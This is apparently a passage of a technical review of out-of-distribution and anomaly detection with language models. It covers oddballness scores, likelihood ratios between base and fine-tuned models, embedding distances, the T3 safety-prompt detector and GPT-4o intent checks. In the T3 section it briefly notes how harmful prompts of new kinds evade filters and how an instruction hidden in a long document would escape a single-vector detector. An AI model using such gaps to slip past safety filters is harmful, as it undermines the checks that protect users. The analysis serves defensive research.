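One test of oddballness used essays by learners of English, where the task is to mark the wrong words. Performance was measured by F0.5, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision. With GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model, F0.5 was 38.9 for a simple probability threshold and 40.5 for oddballness. Taking the higher of the oddballness values from GPT-2 XL and RoBERTa-large raised it to 43.2. This combination may help because GPT-2 predicts a word only from the words to its left, while RoBERTa also uses the words to its right.

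Oddballness also beat probability in all six tests with Mistral 7B, a larger model, on learner texts in Czech, German, Italian, Swedish and English. The gains ranged from 1.0 to 5.3 points. A rule that flags any token outside the model's K most likely predictions did worse than both.

These are consistent improvements to a weak detector. The best supervised system in the comparison, trained on labelled errors, had an F0.5 of 72.9. The small version of GPT-2 slightly outperformed Mistral 7B on the English essays. Graliński and colleagues suggest that the models flag words that are correct but not fluent, which intermediate learners often produce.

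The tests weren't entirely unsupervised either, because the researchers chose each threshold on development data with labelled errors. But an oddballness threshold is more likely than a probability threshold to work on a new dataset. The best oddballness thresholds for the different languages were fairly close together, while the best probability thresholds ranged from 0.00006 to 0.003.

Yan and colleagues didn't compare SIM with oddballness, although their grammar dataset would suit it. Oddballness needs no training or memory bank, so it would be a useful baseline on that dataset.

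### Comparing a model with its base

Another remedy is to divide out whatever makes a text improbable in general. Many developers have both a pretrained base model and a version fine-tuned on their own data. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, score a text by the ratio of the two probabilities:

s(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)

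A language model's probability for a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens:

log s(x) = Σₜ [log p_base(xₜ) − log p_tuned(xₜ)]

where each probability depends on the preceding tokens. Take a model fine-tuned on legal documents. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "plaintiff" from 0.001 to 0.02, that token adds −3.0 to the score and makes the text look more in-distribution. If it lowers "flour" from 0.01 to 0.002, that token adds 1.6. A rare surname with a probability of one in a million under both models adds nothing, though it would have raised perplexity. The relative Mahalanobis distance works in much the same way, by subtracting the distance to a background distribution.

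The theoretical argument comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If we knew the distribution of OOD texts, the best possible score for a text would be the ratio of its probability under that distribution to its probability under the ID distribution. We don't know the OOD distribution, so we use the base model as a rough description of all human language. Using plain likelihood amounts to assuming that OOD text is a random string of characters, which is a poor assumption for text such as a recipe.

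With the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the AUROCs were:

| In-distribution text | OOD text | Plain likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | SST-2 film-review sentences | 0.9% | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | IMDB film reviews | 77.3% | 100% |
| CLINC150 requests | Out-of-scope requests | 82.0% | 91.5% |
| Normal Enron emails | Spam | 71.9% | 99.2% |
| Normal SpamAssassin emails | Spam | 95.6% | 94.1% |
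| Normal text messages | Spam | 95.7% | 81.0% |

The 0.9% is the length shortcut again, since newsgroup posts are much longer than single sentences. The ratio largely removes the problem.

The ratio is good but not outstanding on near-OOD requests. A detector from Podolskiy and colleagues that uses the intent labels reached 98.2% on the same CLINC150 split. In an earlier test with GPT-2, the ratio did worse than a contrastive training method, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal of that result to larger models. But the contrastive method scored 90.2% on this dataset, only slightly below the ratio, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama did slightly better than the 13-billion one.

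The result on text messages shows a drawback of dividing out general rarity. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so spam isn't the ordinary language that the base model is supposed to represent. A garbled word that is equally improbable under both models adds nothing to the score. If normal text messages are full of slang and typos, fine-tuning may even make garbled words more probable, which would make spam look more in-distribution. The ratio would probably also be poor at detecting the gibberish in the token-labelled SMS set, for the same reason.

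Zhang and colleagues used only the total for each text. The separate terms in that total could be used as token scores, and they would be easy to test on data with word-level labels.

Short questions need another approach because they contain too few tokens. Zhang and colleagues let the fine-tuned model answer the question, then score the answer too. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, a model specialised in mathematics calculated the percentage of states that have one and answered 30. With competition mathematics as the ID data and general reading-comprehension questions as OOD, AUROC was 21.4% for the question alone and 73.9% for the answer given the question. With a legal model and the same OOD questions, however, AUROC was 39.2% for the answer given the question and 90.8% for the answer by itself. Someone without OOD examples could easily pick the wrong score.

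*PROOD* (Tint, 2025) also uses the model's response to the prompt, as a guardrail against harmful or out-of-place requests. It improved F1 over earlier OOD methods by up to 6.3 points, from 87.1 to 93.4.

### What is in-distribution for a model trained on the web?

The ratio treats the fine-tuning data as in-distribution. That is a natural choice for a legal model, but there is no obvious choice of in-distribution data for a general assistant. Developers pretrain assistants on huge, varied collections of text and then adapt them, often by fine-tuning on examples and by reinforcement learning, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes.

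"The training distribution" could mean the pretraining text. In that case the BBC article, the CNN article and the recipe are probably all in-distribution, and there is almost nothing to detect except gibberish. It could also mean the example conversations used for fine-tuning. Then a newspaper page pasted in without a question might count as OOD, although the model was pretrained on millions of such pages. Reinforcement learning makes the training distribution even harder to define, because the model learns from answers it generates, and the distribution of those answers changes during training.

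It makes more sense to define OOD relative to a task. In-distribution text is then whatever the system is supposed to handle, and a sample of such text takes the place of the training data. For example, a bank's assistant should flag a request for a recipe even if its model was trained on many recipes. *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of definition to look for inputs outside a specialised model's domain, based on the model's tolerance to dropout, the random switching-off of some of its units.

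Under this definition, a model is less likely to handle an OOD text badly. The BBC summariser fails on CNN articles because it never learned to summarise them, but a large general model may handle the recipe well. Flagging the recipe enforces a decision about what the system is for. Whoever collects the reference texts makes that decision, and mistakes in the collection cause mistakes in detection.

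### Simple distances in large models

A detector that has a reference sample can measure how far a text is from it in the embeddings of a large model. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) did this in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* with LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. They represented each text by the embedding of its last token, which in a left-to-right model is the only one that can draw on the whole text.

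On far-OOD pairs, the cosine distance had an AUROC of at least 99% at every model size. For near-OOD text, they split the banking and travel intents of CLINC150 in half:

| Model | Banking: AUROC | Banking: FPR95 | Travel: AUROC | Travel: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 89.1% | 58.7% | 88.7% | 73.8% |
| LLaMA 65B | 95.6% | 20.0% | 97.6% | 7.6% |

Scores from the same models' probabilities did much worse. With the 65B model, MSP had an AUROC of 82.3% on banking and 73.9% on travel. MSP uses the probabilities of the class names, and a model without fine-tuning has not learned which names to expect, so the comparison is a little unfair to MSP.

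Liu and colleagues attribute the success of the cosine distance to the shape of the embedding space. BERT's embeddings crowd into a narrow cone, while those of large models spread more evenly in all directions. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and an individual vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Two texts with unrelated (orthogonal) individual vectors then have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99, which is hard to distinguish from the 1.0 of identical texts. Without the shared vector, their similarity would be 0.

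This explains why the cosine distance works, but not why large models separate the texts. The Mahalanobis distance subtracts the mean, so a shared vector doesn't affect it. In the same experiments it did about as well as the cosine distance, with 95.1% on banking and 95.9% on travel for the 65B model. The larger model's embeddings must contain more of what distinguishes one intent from another.

### Trust the Typical

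*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to safety. Its detector, T3, learns what safe prompts look like and treats prompts that differ from them as unsafe. Most filters instead learn to recognise known kinds of harmful prompt, so new kinds can get past them.

Here, "typical" means lying where most points lie, which may not be where the density is highest. In a standard Gaussian distribution with 1,024 dimensions, nearly all points lie about 32 units from the mean, give or take one or two. A point at the mean has the highest density but is extremely atypical. Ganguly and colleagues found that the embeddings of 10,000 safe prompts also form a hollow shell.

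T3 works in three steps:

1. Three text-embedding models each turn the prompt into a vector of length one.
2. For each model, T3 draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It records whether the new prompt lies in any ball and how many contain it. It then draws a ball around the new prompt, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts, and records how many reference prompts fall inside and whether any do.
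3. A one-class support vector machine or a mixture of Gaussians, fitted only to safe prompts, turns the resulting 12 numbers into a score.

Because the second kind of ball depends on the other new prompts, the same prompt can get a different score in different company.

The safe data were about 40,000 prompts from three collections of instructions. Ganguly and colleagues report the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of the harmful ones, the reverse of FPR95. For the version with the support vector machine, some of the results were:

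| Harmful text | AUROC | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive social-media posts) | 99.4% | 2.0% |
| Davidson (hate speech on social media) | 99.1% | 3.5% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 96.8% | 17.2% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 95.8% | 17.3% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 81.0% | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 60.8% | 87.6% |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 58.0% | 87.6% |

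On OffensEval, the specialised safety model with the highest AUROC flagged 75.2% of safe prompts. Perspective, a commercial toxicity filter, was slightly better than T3 on Civil Comments.

The first three rows are hard to interpret because the safe texts are instructions and the harmful ones are posts and comments. A detector that recognised social-media style and ignored toxicity could get similar scores. Scoring harmless posts from the same sources would show how much of the result is due to genre. The tests in 14 or more languages have a similar weakness, since the safe examples are in English and T3 might also flag harmless French text. Genre can't explain all the results, though, because AdvBench also consists of instructions.

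Ganguly and colleagues' own data fit poorly with one reason they cite for why simple distances work, which is that large models' embeddings are evenly spread. If embeddings spread evenly in all directions, the Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances from the mean would rank texts identically. In their comparison of safe and toxic texts, Euclidean distance had an AUROC of 73.3% and Mahalanobis distance had 94.4%. One of their three embedding models, E5, also derives from BERT.

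T3 nevertheless challenges the case for token-level detail. It uses one vector per embedding model, gives good results on several kinds of harmful text, and adds at most about 6% to generation time when it checks a model's output every 20 tokens. Harm often depends on the whole request. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless, but a detector that scored its words separately might flag "kill".

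The benchmarks mostly contain prompts that are harmful throughout. A malicious instruction hidden in a long and otherwise ordinary document would move the document's vector much less, and T3 couldn't identify the malicious line. Inserting AdvBench instructions into safe documents of increasing length would show how long a document can get before a single vector no longer detects them.

T3 and every other method performed close to chance on pairs of chosen and rejected chatbot answers, which can differ by a single word. Ganguly and colleagues blame the reference data, since the answers labelled "safe" also contain plenty of profanity. If so, the failure is not evidence that finer detail would help, because a memory bank of tokens would have stored the same profanity as normal.

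### Asking the model

A language model can also judge a text directly. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) tested this on near-OOD requests by hiding half the intents in each of six datasets. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a list of the remaining intents and a "fallback" option for anything else. They also tried a hybrid, in which a small classifier proposes an intent and GPT-4o accepts or rejects it after seeing examples of that intent.

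These are the results on BANKING77, the collection of questions about online banking:

| Method | ID F1 | OOD recall | OOD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier with a confidence threshold | 92.7 | 42.5 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4o, names of intents only | 77.2 | 66.0 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o, ten examples per intent | 90.6 | 54.9 | 68.9 |
| Hybrid, neutral prompt | 93.0 | 62.7 | 75.0 |
| Hybrid, sceptical prompt | 89.7 | 84.0 | 85.9 |

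A hybrid had the best OOD F1 on all six datasets, and the hybrid approach brought Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B close to GPT-4o. Three of the datasets were private collections of real customer requests, where the best hybrids scored about 88. These private results matter because GPT-4o may have seen the public datasets, including the hidden intents, during training. However, the small classifier is a weak baseline. Its threshold was fixed at 0.9 for every dataset, which may partly explain a lower recall.

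The last two rows differ only in the wording of the prompt, which here serves as the threshold. Wording is a poor threshold because nobody can adjust a sentence until it keeps exactly 95% of ID requests. A yes-or-no answer also discards the information in the model's probabilities. Ganguly and colleagues showed this with LlamaGuard 3, a safety filter built on a language model. When they replaced its verdict with the probability it assigned to "safe", AUROC on the Davidson posts rose from 62.3% to 83.8%.

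Yan and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-nano on single words in the three token-labelled sets. Its token-level AUROC was 92.2% on gibberish but only 47.5% on complaints and 42.4% on grammatical errors. On whole texts it averaged 53.4%, barely above chance. GPT-4.1-nano is a small model from 2025, so we can't judge the strong models of late 2026 from its scores.

The result on complaints may be weak evidence even about GPT-4.1-nano. Complaints are anomalies only because the dataset defines them that way, so a model that hasn't been given the normal reviews, or an explanation of what counts as normal, has no basis for marking "tasteless" as an anomaly. TokenCore, SIM and DiFA all learn from those reviews before the test. A fair comparison would put a sample of them in the prompt, ask a current model to rate how badly each word fits, and score its ratings against the same labels.
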